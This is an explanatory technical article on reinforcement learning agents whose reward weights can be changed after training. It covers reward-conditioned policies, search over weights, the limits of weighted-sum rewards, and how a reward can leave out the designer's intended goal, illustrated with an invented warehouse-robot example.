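# Changing a trained agent's reward weights after training: search methods, misspecified rewards and over-optimisation

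## Reward weights, trained policies and what it means to change the weights later

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical score called the reward. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Engineers use this method to make robots walk and to control animated characters. The reward in such work usually combines several terms, such as credit for speed, a deduction for energy use and a larger deduction for falling. The weight given to each term shapes the behaviour the agent learns. A designer who wants different behaviour normally changes the weights and trains the agent again, which is slow and expensive. Some newer agents take the weights as an input, so a person or a program can change them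 after training.

### Policies and returns

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions. It gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each state s. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters. After each action, the environment moves to a new state s′, and the reward function gives a number r(s,a,s′).

The return is the sum of these numbers over a run. Most formulations discount later rewards, so that a reward t steps ahead counts for only γᵗ of its face value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Since chance can enter both the policy and the environment, the usual yardstick for a policy is its expected return, the average over all the runs it could produce:

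J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

A policy is optimal for a given reward function if no other policy has a higher expected return.

### A reward as a weighted sum

Designers seldom have a single quantity to reward. They choose several reward components, each of them one measured term such as forward speed or energy used, and multiply each by a number, its reward weight, before adding them up:

r(s,a,s′) = w · φ(s,a,s′) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

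Here φ is the list of components and w is the list of weights. *Hindsight Reward Tweaking via Conditional Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses this form for simulated walking and running robots, with components for forward progress, staying healthy (in effect, upright), control effort and contact forces. *AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi and colleagues, 2025) uses seven components for a controller that makes animated characters and physical robots imitate recorded motions. The nominal weights are the ones a designer would use by default. In the tasks of Wei and colleagues, every nominal weight was 1.

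In this invented example, a warehouse robot carries parcels in a building where people also work. Its four possible behaviours differ in hourly deliveries (D), energy used (E) and near misses with people (N).

| Behaviour | Deliveries D | Energy E | Near misses N | Reward at w = 1 (D − E) | Intended goal (D − 3N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Steady | 12 | 5.8 | 0 | 6.2 | 12 |
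| Medium | 14 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 11 |
| Fast | 17 | 12 | 6 | 5 | −1 |

The robot's reward is D − wE, where the components D and E are deliveries and energy, and w is the weight on energy. The nominal value is w = 1. At that weight Medium scores 7, more than any other behaviour, so the nominal reward selects it. The warehouse operator, however, wants to maximise D − 3N, where N is the number of near misses.

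Because expectations and sums are linear, a policy's expected return under any weights equals the same weighted sum of its expected returns on the separate components. Alegre and colleagues write this as J(π) = w · E[Σ γᵗφ]. Each policy thus has a fixed list of expected component totals, and the weights only determine how to add them. The table is therefore enough to calculate the reward of each behaviour for any weight on energy, without observing the robot again.

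### Why one weight can stay fixed

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number therefore leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so only the ratios between the weights matter. If the warehouse reward becomes 2D − 2E, the four behaviours earn 12, 12.4, 14 and 10 instead of 6, 6.2, 7 and 5, and their order stays the same. Multiplying by zero would make all policies equal, and multiplying by a negative number would reverse the order.

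Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if positive scaling and two further operations can turn one into the other. One operation, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ assigns a number to each state. Over a run, these additions cancel except for a starting-state term that is the same for every policy. The other operation moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. So unless the reward components are related in one of these ways, changing the ratios between their weights alters the ranking of at least some policies, though the best policy may stay the same.

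With n weights, then, only n − 1 can be chosen independently, and researchers use different conventions to remove the extra one. Wei and colleagues fix one weight as an "anchor" (forward progress, at 1.0) and vary the others against it. In AMOR the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The warehouse reward uses an anchor too, since a delivery always counts for 1 and only w is left to set.

The rule fails when the training objective contains a term that does not grow with the reward. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) trained a four-legged robot with an objective that adds a bonus for randomness in the choice of actions, to aid exploration. A coefficient called the temperature sets the size of the bonus. Doubling all rewards without changing the temperature makes the best policy less random, exactly as halving the temperature would.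 Haarnoja and colleagues warn that a badly chosen reward scale can drastically degrade performance in such methods.

A penalty for straying from the initial policy causes the same difficulty. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates training on a task simple enough for exact calculation, with the reward scaled relative to the penalty by factors between 1/16 and 64. With factors above 1, the altered objective kept rising, but the original objective peaked at around step 70 and then fell. The original objective did not fall with factors below 1, but training levelled off at a much lower reward. Fixing an anchor weight under this type of objective also fixes the overall scale, and that choice affects training. Wei and colleagues set the coefficient on the randomness bonus to zero in one of their two training methods, so fixing the anchor weight had no drawback there.

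### Training reward, fitness measure and intended goal

So far, "reward" has meant the training reward, which the learning algorithm maximises. A fitness measure is a score for comparing existing policies, or different settings of one policy. The intended goal is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down.

The experiments of Wei and colleagues had all three. The training reward combined forward progress with costs. The stated aim was to move forward as fast as possible without falling. The fitness measure was the average distance covered in 1,000 steps, over 50 runs with different random seeds. To keep this average stable, Wei and colleagues left out runs that ended in a fall, and gave a score of zero only if there were more than ten falls. This is sensible, but the measure differs slightly from the aim, because a setting whose agent fell a few times could score as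 well as one whose agent never fell.

Much of the theory similarly separates the designer from the agent. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats the reward as a signal through which a designer conveys preferences to a separate learning agent. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) distinguishes the reward function that represents the designer's preferences from the proxy that the agent optimises. The proxy only approximates the preferences, because they are complex and hard to specify exactly. The same difficulty applies to a fitness measure, which somebody also has to write down. Wei and colleagues set the problem aside by assuming that the reward components are "well capable of conveying the designer's goal". The warehouse reward does not meet that assumption, because it has no term for near misses.

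### The optimal reward problem

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg showed in a series of papers that training an agent directly on the designer's measure of success can be a mistake, even when that measure is good. They started from evolution. Reproductive success is the measure of an animal's fitness, but animals also find eating and play rewarding.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, framed the choice of reward function as a search problem. Their setup has an agent, a set of reward functions it could learn from, a range of environments and a fitness function F that scores the agent's whole history. The optimal reward function is the one that yields the highest expected F when the agent learns from it, and it need not resemble F.

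In their first experiment, an agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for each time step the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not add to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The best of 3,240 candidate reward functions penalised thirst, giving a hungry agent −0.05 when it was thirsty and −0.01 when it was not. Fitness depended heavily on the size of this penalty and peaked when the two rewards differed by 0.04. Rewards that made quenched thirst too attractive produced agents that drank at the expense of eating.

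In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues report a later experiment that used a weighted sum and gave a more extreme result. A worm lies at the end of one of three dead-end corridors, and the agent can detect it only from the same square. Once eaten, the worm reappears in one of the other corridors. The reward had one component for eating and another for doing things the agent had not done recently. With all the weight on eating, which is the fitness measure itself, agents ate an average of 1.09 worms in 10,000 steps, while agents that moved at random ate 60.5. The best weights the search found were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty, and those agents ate 408.7. The agent's internal model could not keep track of which corridors were already known to be empty, so an agent rewarded only for eating got stuck waiting for food in the wrong places, which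 the novelty component prevented by keeping the agent moving.

This advantage comes from the agent's limitations. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ran a version in which the agent could see the worm but could plan only a set number of steps ahead. An agent that planned eight or more steps ahead, enough to reach the worm from anywhere, behaved optimally with the designer's reward, so no other reward could improve on it. An agent that did no planning acted at random whatever the reward. Between these two extremes, a tuned reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two additional steps of planning.

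The optimal reward can never do worse than training on fitness directly, but this is true by definition, because candidate rewards are judged by fitness and the direct translation of fitness into reward is always among them. In these experiments, the designer's goal was the number of worms eaten, so fitness measured that goal exactly. The result justifies training a weak learner on something other than the goal, but it doesn't protect against a fitness measure that is wrong.

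### Retraining, changing the condition and searching

Solving the optimal reward problem this way takes a lot of computation, because an agent has to learn from scratch under each candidate reward. Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 reward functions in one of their grid worlds, which would be infeasible with a large neural network. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) proposes adjusting the reward during the agent's lifetime instead, but Wei and colleagues object that this method needs an explicit model of the environment, which is impractical for complex tasks.

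Designers still usually change a trained agent's reward weights by retraining it, which produces a new policy fitted to the new weights. The designer picks weights, runs the learning algorithm, looks at the result and starts again, a cycle that Wei and colleagues describe as "trial-train-test". The cycle takes longer in robotics because weights that work in simulation often fail on the real robot. Alegre and colleagues report that smoothness typically needs a much higher weight on real hardware.

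A reward-conditioned policy, π(a|s,c), is trained under many reward weightings and receives a description of the current weights, c, along with the state. This description is called the condition, and it is usually the weight vector after rescaling. For instance, if a weight ranged from 0.8 to 1.2 in training, Wei and colleagues map that range onto −1 to 1, so a weight of 1.1 becomes a condition of 0.5. The condition space is the set of all conditions that can be entered. After training, the network's parameters stay fixed (the policy is frozen), and its behaviour can be adjusted only by changing c.

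If the warehouse robot has a reward-conditioned policy, the operator can raise its energy weight from 1 to 1.5 without retraining it. The operator enters the new number, which takes effect at the robot's next action. The system does no further learning and does not need to compute a reward. Because the change does not optimise the policy again, the robot's behaviour suits the new weights only to the extent that the network learned during training how to act under such weights.

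Searching over conditions requires a fitness measure as well as the frozen policy. A program, such as an evolutionary algorithm, tries many conditions, uses the measure to score the behaviour each one produces, and keeps the best. Each trial takes far fewer steps than training. In one set of experiments, Wei and colleagues trained for about 80 million steps, while scoring a single condition took 50 runs of 1,000 steps, about 1/1,600 of the training total.

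An operator who enters a higher energy price can explain why, whereas a search selects the weights that score best on a fitness measure. No designer may have thought to describe the task with those weights.

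## Training one policy to act under many reward weights

Wei and colleagues trained their reward-conditioned policies with ordinary learning algorithms. They changed little besides how the simulator sets the reward weights and the network's inputs.

### The training loop

The designer first chooses the reward components, assuming that they can express the intended goal. No later step checks this assumption. The designer then picks one weight as the anchor and sets a range for each of the others, assuming that weights drawn from these ranges are likely to produce the desired behaviour. Wei and colleagues argue that choosing a reasonable range is much easier than choosing an exact value. They used narrow ranges around nominal weights of 1: 0.8 to 1.2 for two simulated robots, the two-legged Walker2d and the running HalfCheetah, and 0.95 to 1.05 for the four-legged Ant.

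The next step rescales the weights into conditions between −1 and 1, because large differences in numerical scale make learning harder. A weight w from a range with midpoint m and half-width h becomes c = (w − m)/h. Training then repeats the following steps:

1. Run a batch of simulated environments in parallel (50 in these experiments) and draw separate weights for each one, uniformly from the ranges.
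2. In each environment, compute the reward with the drawn weights and append the matching condition to every observation.
3. Update the network on the mixed data from all the environments, using an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.
4. After a fixed interval, the refresh period, draw new weights for every environment.

The reward under condition c is

r_c(s,a,s′) = [ξ, M⁻¹(c)] · φ(s,a,s′)

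where ξ is the anchor weight and M⁻¹ converts the condition back into the other weights. Training looks for the network parameters θ that maximise

J(θ) = E_c [ E[ Σ γᵗ r_c(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ] ]

The inner expectation is the ordinary expected return, and the outer expectation averages that return over the conditions. Because the objective is an average, a policy can score well on it and still do badly under some conditions.

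The objective also doesn't force the network to use c. Suppose the warehouse robot trains with energy weights between 0.8 and 1.2. Medium earns the highest reward at every weight in that range, so a policy that ignores c and always behaves like Medium is optimal. Slow becomes the best behaviour only above 4/3, and an operator who later enters 1.5 has no reason to expect this policy to switch to it.

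Wei and colleagues tested the loop with two learning algorithms. One, a version of A3C stabilised with PPO, learns from fresh experience and then discards it. The other, DDPG, keeps past transitions in a replay buffer and samples them at random. Each stored transition includes the condition under which it arose and the reward computed at the time.

Wei and colleagues argue that learning many weightings at once does not need far more data, because most of the learning goes into extracting useful features from the observations, and all the weightings share this work. They gave the conditional and ordinary policies nearly the same amount of training and take their results as support. However, those results compare the ordinary policy with the conditional policy under the best condition that a search found, so they do not show whether the conditional policy performs better or worse than the ordinary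 one at the nominal weights.

### Resampling too often and ranges too wide

Two settings could ruin the training. Performance dropped significantly when the refresh period was too short, and also when the ranges were too wide.

Wei and colleagues explain that a short refresh period exposes the network to many weightings but gives it too little experience under each. In their A3C experiments they drew new weights every 10 updates, so each environment ran for 20,480 steps under one setting. The whole run of 810 updates covered about 4,050 settings. With DDPG they drew new weights every 2,048 steps. If the weight ranges are too wide, much of the training goes into weightings that produce poor behaviour.

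Wei and colleagues describe these experiments as qualitative and give no figures, so it is unclear how short is too short or how wide is too wide. They advise running as many environments in parallel as possible. This matters most for an algorithm that discards its experience, because each update covers only the weightings in use at that moment. For an unfamiliar task, they recommend starting from weights that already work and giving each one a small range.

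### AMOR: a separate value for each component

For each training episode of AMOR, Alegre and colleagues draw the weights uniformly from the whole simplex, the set of all non-negative weights that add up to 1, rather than from a small region around the nominal weights. These draws seldom land near the corners, where one component receives almost all of the weight. With seven weights, a single component receives more than half of the total in about 11% of draws, and more than nine tenths in about seven draws per million.

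Six of AMOR's seven reward components measure how closely the character follows a recorded motion: its upper body, lower body, ankles, hands and feet, overall orientation, and velocities. The seventh rewards smooth movement. The components' raw sizes differ widely, so Alegre and colleagues rescale them before applying any weights. On the robot, they multiply squared joint-angle errors by 7 and squared motor torques by 0.0001. Even equal weights therefore reflect a good deal of the designers' judgement.

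Every component also includes the same bonus for not falling. Without it, a policy that mostly collected penalties could do best by ending the episode as soon as possible. Because the weights add up to 1, this bonus is the same size under every weighting.

The main technical difference from Wei and colleagues lies in the critic, a second network that many algorithms train to predict returns. Wei and colleagues' critic predicts one number, the return under the current weights. AMOR's critic predicts seven, one for each component:

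V(s, x, w) = E[ Σ γᵗ φₜ ]

Here x describes the motion to imitate, and φ is the list of components. The weights remain an input to the critic because the policy acts differently under different weights, but they do not multiply the components inside the sum. They enter when the algorithm updates the policy, through the gradient

∇J = E[ Σ (A(sₜ, xₜ, aₜ) · w) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ, xₜ, w) ]

The advantage A is a list of seven numbers, one for each reward component. Each number estimates how much better the action was on that component than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Multiplying each number by its weight in w and adding the results gives a single number. The update makes the action more likely under those weights if this number is positive, and less likely if it is negative. An action that places the legs accurately but jerks the motors can therefore become more likely under one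 set of weights and less likely under another.

This training is slow. Alegre and colleagues trained each character for 300,000 iterations, which took about five days with 8,192 simulated environments running at once on a single graphics card. They also trained an ordinary PPO policy with all seven weights fixed at 1/7. It converged faster than AMOR, and at the end of training it still earned more reward than AMOR did with the same weights. Alegre and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with longer training but did not test this.

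The trained policy is meant to cover the Pareto front, the set of outcomes that cannot be improved on one reward component without getting worse on another. Alegre and colleagues ran it with 8,192 random weight vectors on each of three motions, and no outcome was worse than another on every component. This is a weak test with seven components, because a poor outcome passes if it beats each other outcome on at least one of them. The comparison with the fixed-weight policy is more informative about how much performance is lost by training one policy for many weights.

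The performance lost by using one policy may depend on how many weights vary. *PCHC* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a humanoid robot to trade off only two objectives in each task. These were stride length and resistance to pushes when walking, and energy use and resistance to pushes when getting up from a fall. The weights on all other rewards stayed fixed to keep the robot stable. The single conditional policy performed comparably to separate policies trained for particular weightings.

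Li and colleagues also say that appending the weights to the observation, as Wei and colleagues did, is often not enough for a humanoid. Their policy blends the outputs of five expert networks in proportions that a fixed formula computes from the weights. They compared this design with a version that learned how to blend the experts, but not with plain appending. They measured how much of the space of outcomes each version's trade-offs covered, and the fixed formula scored 313.78 against the learned version's 306.02 on getting up, and 0.20 against 0.14 on walking.

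### Recomputing rewards from stored experience

Wei et al. and Alegre et al. collect experience under every weighting they want the policy to learn. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026), the agent collects experience only while conditioned on the nominal weights. The replay buffer stores the separate reward components of each transition instead of the combined reward. During training, the algorithm draws a transition from the buffer, picks a weighting, computes the reward under it, and updates the policy and critic conditioned on that weighting.

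Suppose the warehouse robot delivers one parcel and uses 0.5 units of energy. The reward calculated from the stored record is 0.5 at the nominal energy weight of 1, and 0.25 at a weight of 1.5. The robot can learn from the second reward without repeating the delivery, but only if it uses an off-policy algorithm, which can learn about one policy from experience that another policy gathered.

By default, half of the updates use the nominal reward and half use an alternative. Nauman and colleagues build the alternatives in two ways. The first multiplies each nominal weight by a random factor between 0.25 and 4. If a task multiplies its reward components instead of adding them, the weights are exponents, and the random factors scale those exponents. The second uses the reward functions of related tasks, so a simulated dog learning to run also learns from the rewards for standing, walking and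 trotting.

A factor of four is a much wider range than the 20% that Wei and colleagues allowed, but it did no harm here. One likely reason is that the agent never acts under the alternative weights, so its experience stays close to good nominal behaviour.

### Gains on the nominal task

The method is mainly meant to improve performance on the nominal task. Nauman and colleagues added it to SimbaV2, an existing off-policy algorithm, and trained on 23 simulated control tasks with 10 random seeds each. Scores under the nominal reward rose by around 10%, both at the end of training and on average during training. On nine tasks with camera images as input, and a different base algorithm, the final score rose by 10% and the average by 17%. The largest effect came from training on four dog tasks together, where the method reached 80% performance with less than half the experience the original algorithm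 needed.

The network needs information about which reward each update uses. When Nauman and colleagues removed this information and kept everything else the same, performance fell significantly. Without it, the same action in the same state can be good in one update and bad in the next, and the network cannot distinguish the two cases. How the network received the information mattered much less. A fixed vector, a learned code and separate output layers for each reward performed about equally well. This counts somewhat against Li and colleagues' view that the weights need a special architecture, although Nauman and colleagues tested mainly on simulated bodies and measured only the nominal score.

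The method gave no improvement over SimbaV2 with layers 128 units wide (0.3 million parameters), but a clear improvement with layers 512 units wide (2.5 million parameters). The critic has to represent the returns of many rewards at once, which takes capacity. Small networks can still learn to act on a condition, as Wei and colleagues' DDPG policies did with only two hidden layers of 64 units.

Nauman and colleagues also let the agent act under the alternative rewards, drawing a new one at every step. The agent then performed worse on the nominal reward than when it acted only under that reward, but still slightly better than plain SimbaV2. Wei and colleagues had found such rapid switching harmful. The damage may have been smaller here because the algorithm can reuse each transition under any reward, so it does not need long stretches of experience under one weighting.

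The benefit also depends on which alternative rewards are included. On eight humanoid tasks, Nauman and colleagues removed one alternative reward at a time and measured the change in the nominal score. Including a reward helped by 2% on average, but the effect ranged from a 5% loss to a 10% gain. Rewards that resembled the nominal one tended to help less (a correlation of −0.41 between similarity and benefit). They also varied the share of updates that used the nominal reward and got the best results at 70%. The method made updates only about 10% slower and stored a few extra numbers per transition.

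### Steering towards other rewards

Since the policy takes the reward as an input, a user can also request behaviour other than the nominal one. Nauman and colleagues tested this on three simulated bodies. They set target speeds from 0 to 12 for a cheetah, whose nominal task is to run fast, and standing heights from 0.30 to 0.70 for a hopper. For a walking humanoid, they multiplied the weight on control effort by factors from 1/16 to 16. In each case they changed only the reward input and scored the behaviour under the requested reward.

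The reward-conditioned policy averaged 0.58 on the alternative rewards, compared with 0.26 for an ordinary policy, which does not take the reward as an input. It nearly matched a version that also acted under the alternative rewards during training and used three times as much experience. The score fell as the requested reward moved further from the nominal one. This is unsurprising, because an agent that always tries to run fast gathers little experience of standing still.

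The figure of 0.58 is weaker evidence about reweighting than it may seem. Only the humanoid test changes a reward weight, while the other two change a target inside a component. The policy had also trained on all of these alternative rewards through recomputation, so the tests measure how well it learned them from nominal experience and don't show how it would handle a reward absent from training.

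Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026) say in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* that the method's policy generalises poorly to the additional rewards without further training. Their own agents, developed at Sony, do act under the alternative weights. One of them fights machines in the video game *Horizon Forbidden West*. Its reward is a fixed task reward, which serves as the anchor, plus a weighted sum of 18 style rewards, for example for using a certain weapon. The system draws the style weights at random at the start of each episode. During learning, it also recomputes the reward of every stored transition under four more random draws of the weights.

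Drawing all 18 style weights independently worked poorly, because many of the styles are incompatible. Capobianco and colleagues therefore mostly activate one style at a time, at a random strength, and set the other weights to zero. This makes the wide range of weights manageable, but the agent gets little practice with combinations of styles.

### Earlier methods

Most parts of these designs have precedents. In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) studied agents whose weights change while they learn, such as a mining cart when ore prices change. Their network takes the weights as an input and is trained on each stored transition under both the current weights and a randomly chosen earlier set, so that it does not forget old behaviour. They found that experience from one weighting can hinder learning under another, because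 it may include few of the situations that matter under the other. When the weights changed rarely, keeping a deliberately varied store of past runs reduced the average shortfall from the optimum late in training from 0.184 to 0.068. In *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) introduced envelope Q-learning, which immediately uses good behaviour found under one weighting to improve the estimates for others. On a version of *Super Mario Bros.* with five reward components and random weights, it scored 321.2 on average, against 162.7 for a method without this sharing.

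Successor features take a different approach and need no policy that accepts weights as an input. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, define them for a policy π as the expected discounted total of each component after taking action a in state s:

ψ^π(s,a) = E[ Σ γᵗ φₜ ]

The return under any weights is then ψ^π(s,a) · w. This is the calculation that the warehouse table allows for whole behaviours, but done for every state and action. If an agent has a library of policies with known successor features, it can evaluate all of them under new weights without further experience. In each state, it then takes the action with the highest value under any of those policies. This rule is called generalised policy improvement.

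With exact values, the resulting policy is at least as good under the new weights as every policy in the library. It can be better than all of them because it may follow different policies in different states. If the estimated values are wrong by up to ε, the resulting policy's value can fall below that of the best library policy by up to 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 200ε when γ is 0.99. The guarantee only compares the policy with those in the library, so the policy may still be far from optimal for the new weights.

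AMOR's critic learns the same kind of component totals, but for a single policy whose behaviour changes with the reward weights. According to Alegre and colleagues, *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) showed how successor features connect to training for several objectives. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) had already combined successor features with a network that takes a description of the task as input.

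Nauman and colleagues compared their method with two of these earlier approaches on simulated walkers, dogs and humanoids, using 500,000 environment steps. The preference-conditioned method in the table follows Yang and colleagues and gathers experience under many reward weightings. Each cell gives the score on the nominal reward, then on the alternative rewards, averaged over training.

| Method | Walker | Dog | Humanoid |
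|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single-reward training | 790 / 240 | 420 / 162 | 99 / 48 |
| Reward-conditioned, nominal experience only | 828 / 633 | 441 / 324 | 154 / 130 |
| Preference-conditioned, varied experience | 807 / 797 | 238 / 230 | 138 / 136 |
| Universal successor features | 635 / 588 | 48 / 49 | 3 / 4 |

Varied experience gave much better control over the walker and only slightly lowered its nominal score. On the dog, it almost halved the nominal score and also lowered the alternative scores. The dog is harder to control, and at this budget the agent may have had to learn to move competently under one reward before it could learn variations. The successor-feature method did reasonably well on the walker but learned almost nothing on the humanoid.

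## How far new weights can change a trained policy's behaviour

The reachable behaviours of a frozen policy are those it produces under at least one condition in its condition space. Training fixes this set, so an operator or search program that changes the reward weights can only select from it. A behaviour can be missing because no choice of reward weights makes it earn the most reward, or because the network never learned to respond to the condition that should produce it.

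### Why no energy weight selects Steady

Combining reward components in a weighted sum is called linear scalarisation. To see what it can select, assume that the warehouse robot trained on energy weights from 0 to 2 and learned to earn the most reward possible at each. The reward of each behaviour is then a straight line in w:

| Behaviour | Reward D − wE | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 4/3 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
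| Slow | 10 − 4w | 8 | 6 | 4.67 | 2 |
| Steady | 12 − 5.8w | 9.1 | 6.2 | 4.27 | 0.4 |
| Medium | 14 − 7w | 10.5 | 7 | 4.67 | 0 |
| Fast | 17 − 12w | 11 | 5 | 1 | −7 |

Fast earns more than Medium when 17 − 12w > 14 − 7w, which is true when the energy weight w is below 0.6. Medium earns the most when w is between 0.6 and 4/3 (about 1.33), and Slow earns the most above that. Steady beats Slow only if w is below 1.11, and beats Medium only if w is above 1.67. No value of w meets both conditions, so no energy weight makes Steady the best policy.

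Steady is still on the Pareto front, since every behaviour that delivers more parcels also uses more energy. It also scores highest on the intended goal, D − 3N. But no weight selects it, because it lies above the straight line from Slow to Medium on a graph of energy against deliveries. At 12 deliveries, the line is at 5.5 units of energy, and Steady uses 5.8. If Steady used 5.4 units, any weight between 1.25 and 1.43 would select it.

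The same argument covers any number of components. Suppose that choosing at random among some other policies gives average component totals at least as good as policy P's, and better on at least one component. With any positive weights, the random choice then earns a higher average reward than P. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so at least one of those other policies earns more than P, and P is never the best.

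The policies that earn the most under some weights form the convex hull. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a mine owner with two clients who want different minerals. One site has only the first mineral, another only the second, and a third has both but in smaller amounts. The owner may well prefer the third site because it gives each client something, but at every pair of mineral prices, one of the other two sites earns more.

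Trying more weights does not help linear scalarisation find solutions in the concave parts of a Pareto front. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested 11 weight settings on a task whose front has concave parts, and linear scalarisation failed to recover the front. The agents also lost some good solutions they had found earlier in training.

### Filling the gap with mixtures

This argument is weaker if the policy may act at random, because random mixtures can replace the policies in the dents. If the warehouse robot tosses a coin each hour to choose between Slow and Medium, it averages 12 deliveries and 5.5 units of energy, matching Steady's deliveries with less energy. Roijers and colleagues show that mixtures of policies on the convex hull can, on average, match or beat every other policy. The whole Pareto front is needed only if the user's preferences are not a weighted sum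 and the policy must not act at random.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved a related result for policies that randomise their actions in each state, as most neural-network policies do. With finitely many states and actions, the expected component totals these policies can achieve form a convex set, which has no dents. Every outcome on its Pareto front is therefore optimal for some choice of non-negative weights. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for stochastic policies, and gives an example in which some points on the front are not optimal for any weights when policies must be deterministic.

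In practice, the weights still almost never lead to a mixture. The coin toss is optimal only at w = 4/3, where Slow and Medium tie. At 1.33 the robot should always choose Medium, and at 1.34 always Slow. At the tie, a 50:50 mixture earns the same as a 90:10 mixture, so the reward does not determine which one the robot learns. Lu and colleagues note more generally that almost all weights lead to corner policies, and that if a weight does allow a mixture, a tiny change to that weight rules the mixture out.

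Their remedy is to add a strongly concave function of the action probabilities to the reward, which makes behaviour change gradually with the weights instead of jumping. One such function is an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness and which Haarnoja and colleagues used on their walking robot. If the warehouse robot picks one behaviour an hour and has an entropy bonus with a temperature of 0.5, its best policy at w = 4/3 is to choose Slow 41% of the time, Medium 41% and Steady 18%. The robot now sometimes chooses Steady, but Steady is never the most likely choice at any weight, because behaviours with higher rewards get higher probabilities and Steady's reward is never the highest.

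An operator can also produce a mixture by hand, switching the energy weight between 1 and 1.5 every hour. Roijers and colleagues describe an example, adapted from work by White, in which three actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two components. If the discount factor is above 0.5, alternating between the first two actions gives a higher return on both components than always taking the third. Switching at regular intervals also gives steadier results than choosing by coin toss.

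### What a mixture costs

The mixture of Slow and Medium beats Steady only on the components in the reward. On the operator's goal, the mixture scores 10.5, the average of 10 and 11, while Steady scores 12. Half of the mixture's hours contain a near miss. No mixture of Slow, Medium and Fast can score above 11, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. The mixing argument therefore does not cover quantities that the reward leaves out.

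Mixtures can be a poor substitute even when the reward includes everything that matters. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) describes a spaceship that must carry a shipment to another planet and return with the payment. On each leg it can take a slow, safe route, a faster route with pirates, or a teleporter that is instant but fails 15% of the time. The aim is to finish as quickly as possible with at least an 88% chance of success. The best deterministic policy takes the pirate route out and the safe route back. It succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average, but it lies inside the convex hull, so no weights select it.

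A mixture does better than the deterministic policy on both average success and average time. The ship teleports out on 65% of missions and takes the safe route out on the rest, always returning by the safe route. It succeeds 90.25% of the time and takes 13.2 units on average. However, every successful mission under the deterministic policy takes 16 units, while successful missions under the mixture take either 10 or 22. If a customer needs the payment within 16 units, more than a third of the mixture's missions would miss that deadline. Vamplew and colleagues note that a more consistent outcome is preferable for many problems.

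The choice depends on whether the user cares about the average over many runs or about each run. A patient receives a course of treatment once, so a good average over many patients is little help if that one goes badly. Roijers and colleagues add that choosing a treatment at random may be unethical in itself. A similar problem affects fairness between several parties. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that some stochastic policy is always at least as fair as the best deterministic one, but its fairness score uses average returns. A policy can therefore score well even if each run heavily favours one party.

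### Goals that no reward of this kind can express

No choice of weights selects Steady because of the particular components in the robot's reward. A reward of D − 3N would select it. Other goals can't be expressed by any Markov reward, which is a reward that depends only on the current step. A weighted sum of Markov rewards is also a Markov reward, so reweighting can't express these goals either.

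*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney et al., 2021) gives the example of an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, no matter which. The acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. If a reward makes all four optimal, then left and up are both optimal actions in every square, so a policy that goes left in one square and up in the next is also optimal, even though it breaks the rule. The reward cannot make the correct action in one square depend on what the policy does in other squares.

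Abel and colleagues tested how often no reward can express a goal. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and used linear programming to check whether any reward made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no such reward. The share that did have one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. They also proved that a goal can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. Weights that produce the right behaviour in one building may therefore fail in another, and there may be no weights that work in both.

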